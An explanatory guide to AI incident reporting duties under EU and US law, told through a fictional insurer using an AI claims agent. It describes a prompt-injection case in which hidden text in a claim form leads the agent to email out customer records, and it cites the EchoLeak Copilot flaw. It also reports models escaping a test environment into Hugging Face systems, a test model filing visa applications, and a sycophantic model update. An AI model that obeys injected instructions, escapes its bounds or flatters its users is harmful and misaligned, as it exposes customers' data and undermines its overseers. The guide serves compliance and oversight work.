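# AI incident reporting for companies that deploy frontier models: duties, monitoring and cost

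## How AI incident reporting reaches the companies that use the models

AI incident reporting means notifying a public authority when an AI system has caused harm or, under some schemes, has nearly caused it. Most of the legal duty falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require them to report certain events, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). In October 2026 a White House task force also demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

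Most organisations that use frontier models did not help train them. A deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, buys access to a model and connects it to its own records and software. When the model does something harmful there, the harm involves the deployer's files and customers, so the deployer holds much of the evidence, even though the reporting law may not mention deployers.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes reporting from information sharing and response in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Information sharing is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange of safety knowledge. Response means containing the damage and recovering from it. A deployer with a problem starts with response, whether or not anyone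 is required to report it.

### The supply chain and who controls what

The example from here on is a fictional insurer that uses an agent, an AI model that takes a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. The agent reads incoming claims, queries the customer database and emails claimants. Each request the model makes to outside software, such as a database query or an email, is a tool call. A trace is the time-ordered record of a whole run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and results.

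A language model by itself only produces text. Ordinary code around it, called scaffolding, combines the agent's instructions and the text of the claim into one input and sends it to the model. If the reply requests a tool call, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. This loop repeats until the claim is dealt with. The difficulty about evidence arises because different companies own different parts of the loop.

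The frontier developer trains the model and holds its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A cloud host runs the model on its computers and sells access to it, although some developers do their own hosting. An integrator builds a claims-handling product on the model and sells it to insurers. The insurer, as deployer, connects the product to its database and mail server. A large insurer might skip the integrator and write the scaffolding itself, in which case it gains control and loses a supplier to ask for help. Contracts vary, but a common division looks like this:

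| Part of the system | Who usually controls it | What the insurer usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training | Frontier developer | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Model version | The developer releases and retires versions; the integrator or insurer chooses among them | A name, which may be a general one that the developer can point at a newer release |
| Standing instructions and scaffolding | Integrator | Its own additions, perhaps little else |
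| Permissions, such as which records the agent may open and whom it may email | Insurer | Everything |
| Claims, customer records and tool results | Insurer | Everything |
| Logs of the model's inputs and outputs | Whichever company runs each component | Whatever its contracts and its own logging provide |

No company in this chain has all the information about an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem across the industry, where signs of an incident are scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers.

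The EU AI Act mainly labels these companies as providers, which supply an AI system or model under their own name, or deployers, which use a system in their work. A person who uses a chatbot privately is neither. One incident can involve both a provider and a deployer. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to apply these labels to 9,001 incidents from public databases. Agreement between the models, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 on who had provided the system and from 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed it. Deployers therefore seem harder to identify from public records.

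### Incidents and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several listed harms, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the insurer's agent mixes up two claimants with the same surname and emails one person's medical report to the other, the error plausibly qualifies. If the insurer's mail filter blocks the message because the address does not match the claim, the event is a near miss, meaning that it could have caused reportable harm but did not.

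The reporting laws use narrower terms than "incident". The EU AI Act uses "serious incident", which covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 uses "critical safety incident", which is narrower and mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk. The misdirected medical report might count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act, but it would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident under SB 53.

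Whether mandatory reporting should include near misses is still disputed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from a research institute, recommends including them. The Frontier Model Forum prefers to leave them to voluntary channels, arguing that broad triggers produce so many reports that important ones get lost. In the blocked email example, the record is in the insurer's mail filter, and the developer cannot tell that the filter did anything. A law that required developers to report near misses in their customers' systems would therefore make them ask those customers for information far more often than a law limited to deaths and disasters.

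The definitions depend on causes as well as harms. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not an outsider is harmed. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US administration's term for advanced AI.) The definition excludes actions that an attacker induced. If a fraudster hides text in a claim form telling the agent to email out customer records, and the agent complies, the primary cause is the attack, so this is not a control incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written for a NIST workshop, similarly distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm caused by their misuse or malfunction.

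The fraudster's trick is called prompt injection, and it has a real precedent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public advisories omit the details that would show why the assistant followed the instructions.

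An email sent from the insurer because of an attack looks the same from outside as one sent because of a mix-up. Telling them apart requires the claim form and the full input to the model, and preferably the model's written reasoning. In the insurer's case, three different companies could hold these records.

### Why reports exist, and why a developer needs its customers' facts

One purpose of incident reporting is to warn companies about faults they may share. A fault in a model version may affect every company that runs it, and only someone who hears from several of them will notice that they have the same problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) presents reporting by developers and downstream users as a way to narrow the gap between what industry and government know, and to coordinate fixes. Companies publish little voluntarily. Among 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger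 and colleagues could match to companies' securities filings, the companies had reported fewer than 2%. That figure measures disclosure to investors and would not include confidential reports to a regulator.

A second purpose is to investigate why the event happened and what would prevent another. The third is to help companies learn from one another's incidents. Hoefer argues that an accumulation of near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford argue for collecting reports from users as well as developers, because many risks depend on context and may appear only after deployment. For example, no laboratory test of the model would include this insurer's database, with its duplicate surnames.

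According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. They must also give downstream developers and users clear channels for reporting to them. A draft of the code asked for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". For the misdirected medical report, reconstructing that chain depends heavily on the insurer. The developer can't tell from its own systems whether the database query returned one person or two, which address the customer record held at that moment, or whether someone had widened the agent's permissions the week before, unless that information happened to pass through the model.

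Ezell and colleagues list eighteen kinds of information that help explain or reconstruct an agent incident. Seven concern the agent's tools, including what they allowed it to do, what state they were in and what errors they returned. When an agent works inside a customer's systems, the customer is the natural source for most of this tool information. The paper suggests that developers ask users to share it voluntarily, as many software makers already do with diagnostic data.

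The developer may not have kept even the material that did pass through it. The same paper notes that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. An insurer that handles medical files has good reason to want such an agreement, but the insurer, perhaps with its integrator, then holds the only copy of the evidence.

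The first sign of trouble may also reach the company that uses the model. A claimant who receives a stranger's medical report, for example, will probably call the insurer, not knowing which company trained the model. A study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of them. That figure covers faults in cloud services, so it does not apply directly to the harms that reporting laws list.

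Companies that deploy a model also have little insight into why its behavior changes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. Even with full access to the model and its training, OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis, that several changes had combined badly although each looked beneficial on its own. If an insurer's agent began to accept doubtful claims after a similar update, the insurer would see the pattern in its payouts but have almost no means of tracing the cause. A record of the model's reasoning, if the insurer could get one, would be of limited help because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

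The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that made AI incident reporting urgent are a poor guide to how it applies to companies that use the models. The best known of these incidents began in the developers' own tests, where the developer already had many of the records.

### The claim about customers, and three kinds of work

Developers' reporting duties plausibly create work for customers who see little of the model. A developer that must explain an incident within days has a motive to write contracts that require customers, for example, to keep their traces for a year, report incidents to it within 24 hours and make an engineer available. Lawyers call these flow-down clauses, meaning terms that pass one party's legal duty, or part of the work it requires, to another.

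Arguments that AI incident reporting reaches the companies that use the models often support a different conclusion. RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software and so has an interest in the matter, points out that a company outside a law's threshold for frontier developers must still find out which of its processes used a faulty model, what data passed through it and whom it affected. That is true, but the company would need to find this out even if no developer had a duty to report. An insurer, for example, would still need to know whose medical report went astray.

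Some evidence also suggests that developers' reporting duties do not yet reach the companies that use their models. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the US state laws, so developers have little reason to ask customers for facts under those laws. The federal *Key Practices* are voluntary and meant mainly for developers, though they "may also apply to deployers". Under one of the practices, it is the developer who sets up a channel for reports from affected third parties. This evidence does not settle the question, because a contract term about keeping traces costs the same in a year without incidents.

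Testing the claim fairly requires separating three kinds of work that look alike in a budget. The first is work the law requires of the deployer itself. Data-protection law, for example, may require the insurer to notify a regulator about the misdirected report, just as it would if a clerk had sent it. The second is work a developer passes on to the deployer, through a flow-down clause or a request during an investigation. The third is monitoring that a prudent deployer would do anyway, such as running the mail filter or checking a sample of the agent's emails.

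The work that a developer's reporting duty passes on to a deployer consists of the tasks that would disappear without that duty. If the insurer already keeps traces for three months to diagnose its own faults, and a new contract requires twelve, at most the extra nine months count as work passed on. Even those might not count, because the developer might have wanted the longer period anyway, to investigate misuse or defend itself in court. A flow-down clause is therefore weak evidence that the reporting duty passed work on, unless something links the clause to that duty.

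The cost of prudent monitoring is also hard to separate from the cost of a reporting law, because many companies do not yet monitor as prudence would suggest. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Preparing for AI incidents*, observes that few organisations have updated their crisis plans to cover AI. When such a company first buys logging and monitoring in the year a reporting law takes effect, the expense can easily be mistaken for a cost of the law. Official guidance does not yet settle where the boundary lies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

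## Finding which reporting duties apply

A company that deploys a frontier model can work out its reporting duties from four facts: its legal role, where it operates, what it uses the system for and what harm occurred. Checking them in that order saves work because an early answer often makes the later ones unnecessary. For example, a hospital in Ohio that only uses a model has no duty under the three American state laws on frontier AI, however serious the incident, because those laws bind only developers. The EU AI Act gives deployers their own reporting duty, but it covers only certain uses and does not start until December 2027. For most deployers, current reporting deadlines come from older laws on privacy, cybersecurity and finance.

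### Role: provider or deployer

Under the AI Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name for its own use counts as a provider, even if it never sells the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition. If the fictional insurer builds its claims agent by writing its own scaffolding around a frontier model, it is plausibly both the agent's provider and its deployer. If it instead buys the integrator's finished product, it is only a deployer.

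A deployer can also become a provider later. The Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, mostly those used for purposes on a fixed list, such as hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 25 (consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

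Changing the purpose is the easiest of these to do by accident. Suppose the insurer bought its agent to summarise claims, and an actuary starts using it to set individual premiums for health insurance. Pricing life and health insurance for individuals is on the high-risk list, so the insurer would become the provider even though nobody had changed the code. Its duties would then include quality management, technical documentation and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. It is unclear whether a contract could shift these duties, because Article 25 mentions reassigning duties by contract only for a company that rebrands a system.

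Substantial modification, which is harder to recognise, means a change that the provider's original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) did not foresee, and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An insurer might well make such a modification if it replaced the model inside an integrator's high-risk product with one the integrator had never assessed. When a developer points a general model name at a newer release, the insurer has changed nothing itself, and there is no obvious reason to treat the insurer as the provider.

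The company that first sold the system must help a new provider. A July 2026 amendment specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and added fines for refusing it. However, the seller does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. If the integrator's terms say this, the insurer could have a provider's duties without a right to this help.

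Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a company's own examples, is unlikely to make the deployer the provider of the model itself. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. An insurer training a frontier model on old claim letters would use a tiny fraction of that.

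### Place: which authority has a claim

The AI Act covers deployers established or located in the EU, as well as providers and deployers elsewhere when the system's output is used in the EU. An insurer in Chicago whose AI agent emails a decision to a policyholder in Lyon should assume that the Act applies to that decision.

Providers of high-risk systems report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the member state where the incident occurred. If they do not know where it occurred, they report to the authority in the member state where the deployer's business is located, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

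Since July 2026, providers of some high-risk systems have generally reported to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, instead of a national authority. This applies if one corporate group built both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model beneath it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. An integrator that builds on another company's model usually still reports to a national authority. Deployers outside the provider's group also remain under national supervision, so if an insurer buys a claims product directly from a frontier developer, its own notice and the developer's report could go to different authorities.

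### Use: high-risk systems and the new dates

The insurer's claims agent, as described so far, is probably not high-risk, because general claims handling is not on the list. The Act defines a "serious incident" for any AI system but requires reporting only for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. The insurer could therefore have an incident that fits the definition and still have no duty to report it under the AI Act.

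The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The postponed rules include the deployer's duty to notify incidents and the Article 25 rules on becoming a provider.

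It does not include Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the Act's general application beginning on 2 August 2026, as originally planned, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date for the reporting duty. Formally, then, providers of high-risk systems must already report serious incidents, although the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply.

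Article 73 probably has little practical effect until December 2027, because a duty on "providers of high-risk AI systems" is hard to enforce before the classification rules apply. Article 111 supports this reading. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, which would include every system in use today, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, the legislators amended the handling of Article 73 reports in the same regulation and left the article's start date unchanged. A provider whose system contributed to a death would therefore be unwise to assume it needn't report before December 2027. Deployers don't face this uncertainty, because the amendment expressly postponed their duty.

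Under Article 111, some systems may also stay outside the high-risk rules for years. An insurer that buys a pricing system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design would not have to give any notice under the AI Act in 2028. It is uncertain how long this exemption lasts for a product built on a frontier model, because integrators often replace the underlying model and it is unclear whether a replacement counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes.

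Article 27 will also require insurers that use AI to price life or health cover to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must include what they will do if the risks materialise, and they must send the results to the market surveillance authority.

### Harm: what counts as a serious incident

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and asked for comments by 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The guidance remains the most detailed official explanation of the term "serious incident", but its figures and examples could change because it is still a draft.

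The draft defines the cause of an incident broadly. Misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour can count as incidents or malfunctions. A malfunction counts as causing harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even when a person took the final step. For example, a system might analyse a medical image wrongly and lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Harm from users' own unexpected errors does not count.

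The harms themselves are narrower:

| Type of harm | What the Commission's draft adds |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | Includes an illness that requires a hospital stay or prolongs one |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Must be both serious and irreversible, such as the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights law | Must interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, as when a hiring system excludes candidates by ethnicity |
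| Serious harm to property | Must impair the property's intended use; the cost should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price |
| Serious harm to the environment | Considers the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage |

The large-scale condition is important for companies that handle personal data. The Act does not attach the word "serious" to fundamental-rights infringements, so its wording could cover one medical report sent to the wrong claimant. Under the draft, one such report would almost certainly not count, even if it came from a high-risk system.

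A provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete.

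Article 73 sets these deadlines from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The phrase may refer only to cases where the deployer must report. It might also mean that a deployer's knowledge starts the provider's deadline, which would give providers a strong reason to demand very fast notice from their customers. The Commission's draft mostly refers to the provider's own awareness, which favours the narrower reading.

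### What a deployer must do under the AI Act

From December 2027, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system to immediately inform first the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours.

If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer. The draft treats a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. If a small integrator has gone out of business, or does not staff its inbox at weekends, the insurer could therefore become responsible for the official report, the investigation, a risk assessment and corrective action. It would have to do this without access to the model's weights and perhaps without the integrator's scaffolding.

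The investigating company would also take on the duty to tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples to consider. Engineers who rewrite an agent's instructions to see whether the fault goes away could destroy evidence, so they need to save a copy of the original set-up first.

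Deployers also have a notification duty that does not depend on harm. If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system, used according to its instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. This would cover some near misses. If the insurer's pricing system produced discriminatory quotes and a reviewer caught them before anyone received one, no serious incident would have occurred, but the insurer might still have to give notice and stop using the system.

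Financial companies already subject to EU rules on internal governance satisfy the AI Act's general monitoring duty by following those rules. This exemption is worded to cover only monitoring, so the duty to report incidents still applies. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, though financial companies keep them as part of their existing regulatory records.

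The law assigns all this work to the deployer. If the insurer hires someone in 2027 to handle Article 26 notices, the expense is a cost of AI regulation, but not one that a developer passed on.

### What frontier developers report in the EU

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the summer's amendment did not postpone it.

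The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to help show compliance, sets more exact deadlines in its ninth safety and security commitment. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to make its first report for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other listed harms. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

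The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, so applying it to a model takes some interpretation. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

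Article 55 matters to a deployer mainly because it can lead a developer to ask the deployer for facts. If a model contributed to a patient's death in a hospital, the developer would have 10 days to file its first report under the Code, and most of the facts would be in the hospital's records. The hospital has no Article 55 duty, so unless an authority asks directly, whether it must answer depends on its contract.

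### The three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. A model between the two thresholds could be subject to reporting in the EU but not in these states. Developers often do not publish how much computing power they used, so a deployer may be unable to tell which thresholds its model exceeds.

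California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

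A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain ways of contributing, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of the model's developer or user.

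The developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also requires the Office to let the public submit reports. A deployer may use that channel but does not have to.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original version differed more from California's SB 53, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the final version as harmonising directly with it. The main difference for incident reporting is that RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report. They report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

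Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also known as SB 315, starts on the same day. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists a 72-hour reporting period and a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation. The law's best-known requirement, an annual independent audit of large developers, starts in January 2028 along with its safety-framework duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) summarises it as mass casualties or property damage through weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or a model escaping its developer's control.

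None of the three laws requires deployers to report. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the Illinois law as "not aimed at the AI tools most businesses build or customize in-house". Fine-tuning a model does not change this in California, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold.

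A developer that asks a customer for incident facts under these laws is passing on work that the laws assign to the developer. These laws give the clearest legal support for the claim that reporting duties burden customers, but the incidents that trigger them are also the rarest. Like the misdirected medical report, a biased quote or a week of bad claims decisions would fall short of a critical safety incident. The 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois may still lead developers to require faster notice in their contracts, since they cannot know in advance which customer will have a critical safety incident.

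Regulators have not settled how much detail they want. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make, and says the state will need to make sure government gets enough information about serious incidents. If California asks for more about how a model was being used, customers will probably get more questions.

### The White House demand and the federal bills

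Until October 2026, the federal government had no public reporting rule for frontier AI. The White House had prepared an oversight framework, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models caused before release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and even the companies it had consulted were working largely from memory.

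Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, 19 of them in August. Officials processed none of the applications, and the model did not compromise the department's systems. On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported the response of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force told AI companies that they must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step.

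The statement is not a statute, and it named no penalty or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described it as the task force's first "action". A week later the task force began work with a 120-day deadline and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A developer that depends on government goodwill therefore has good reason to comply even without a legal duty.

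The statement's reference to companies and "their models" fits frontier developers best. It is unlikely to be meant for an insurer that runs another company's model. It is less clear whether it covers an integrator that sells a fine-tuned model under its own name, so an integrator in that position might ask its lawyers. The voluntary *Key Practices* from NIST, NSA and CISA set no legal deadline for anyone.

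Several bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict an advanced model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", CFO Dive reported. A deployer could then suddenly lose a model it relies on. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes two other major proposals. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. None of these was law on 4 December 2026.

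Companies should also check whether the measures on a list of state measures are laws or only bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* discusses bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Companies can track the bills, but they have no duties under them unless they pass.

### The AI reporting duties together

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Time limit | Status in December 2026 |
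|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider first, then importer or distributor and national authority | Serious incident | Immediately; 24 hours in the draft guidance | Starts December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority, or AI Office in some cases | Serious incident with a likely causal link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Formally applies; practical effect before December 2027 doubtful |
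| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | In force |
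| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | The state | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Starts January 2027 |
| White House statement | AI companies, apparently developers | Federal government | Security incident involving the company's models | Immediately | A demand with no stated penalty |

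Only the Article 26 row covers companies that merely use a system. The Article 73 row applies to a company that builds its own high-risk system or changes the purpose of an ordinary system.

### Deadlines that already bind deployers

Older reporting laws depend on what happened to data, services or investors, whether or not AI was involved. The main ones that a deployer is likely to meet are these:

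| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The company that decides how personal data is used | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours to the data-protection authority |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Essential and important companies in sectors such as energy, health and transport | Significant incident affecting network or information systems | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
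| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | Major incident in information technology | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; later reports follow |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Designated critical entities | Significant disruption of an essential service, actual or potential | 24 hours |
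| US securities rules | Companies listed in the US | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after deciding that it is material |
| New York financial cybersecurity rules | Companies the state licenses, including insurers | Certain cybersecurity incidents | 72 hours |
| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | Hospitals, health insurers and similar organisations | Breach of unsecured health information | At most 60 days to tell the people affected |

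The GDPR covers the insurer's misdirected medical report. The insurer decides why and how it processes claimants' data, so it must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the error is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That exception is hard to use here because a stranger received medical details. If the risk to the claimant is high, the insurer must tell the claimant too. An integrator that processes the data on the insurer's behalf must inform the insurer without undue delay. The frontier developer may have no reporting duty, though the insurer might need its help to find out whether the agent made the same mistake elsewhere.

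Integrators have another deadline of their own under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and other products with digital elements. Its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, according to the copy on Springlex. A manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. If a fraudster used hidden text in a claim form to exploit a flaw in the integrator's software, the integrator might have to give that warning while the insurer prepared its GDPR notice.

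These laws overlap with the AI Act, but the Act removes some of the duplication. If a provider of a listed high-risk system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 limits its AI Act reports to infringements of fundamental-rights law. The Commission's draft applies this to financial companies under DORA. An insurer that built its own health-pricing system would report a major outage under DORA only. It would report under the AI Act if the system inferred people's genetic predispositions from their pharmacy purchases and raised their premiums, which is one of the draft's examples. The draft leaves the overlap with the GDPR for later guidance, so a company should plan to file both reports when one event meets both tests.

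The deadlines also run from different events. The GDPR period starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, DORA's four hours when it classifies the incident as major, and the American securities deadline when it decides the incident is material. A company could therefore miss the GDPR deadline before it has decided whether the incident is material to investors. Both the GDPR and Article 73 allow an incomplete first report, so a deployer can file one while it waits for its integrator or developer to explain what the model did.

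## Agreeing with the developer who reports, keeps records and pays

An insurer that files an incomplete first report usually needs help from its developer or integrator to complete the final one. The reporting laws seldom require them to help, so the insurer depends on its contracts with them. Those contracts also determine what the developer can ask of the insurer when the developer has its own report to write.

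OpenAI's and Anthropic's published standard business terms require customers to supply some information, supervise their agents and bear most losses, but do not require them to report AI incidents to the developer. Large customers negotiate private contracts, which may require more.

### How a developer's duty could become a customer's work

The most direct route is a request for evidence. If a patient's death were linked to a model, for example, the developer would ask the hospital for the trace, the hospital's engineers would export it, lawyers would remove what the hospital could not share, and someone would answer the follow-up questions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with "reasonable requests for information" that support compliance with its usage policy. That would cover an inquiry into a customer's misuse, but it fits less well if Anthropic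 only wants to complete a regulator's form about a fault in its own model.

Other companies ask customers for evidence for other purposes. OpenAI (2025), in its data processing addendum, requires customers to help it meet its duties under data-protection law. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* goes further, requiring customers who want Microsoft's protection against copyright claims to test for copied material, keep the results and hand them over if someone makes a claim. The use of such duties for AI incident reports is still a prediction.

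Flow-down clauses already exist. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces wording from three software contracts that binds an integrator's customers to "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) similarly lists policies from Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon in one document. These clauses mostly pass down rules on acceptable use and warnings about accuracy. Developers can write more demanding clauses. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires its own subcontractors to apply specified safeguards to every system, person and process that handles confidential data. The standard customer terms contain nothing similar about AI incidents, which is some evidence that developers have not yet passed their reporting duties down.

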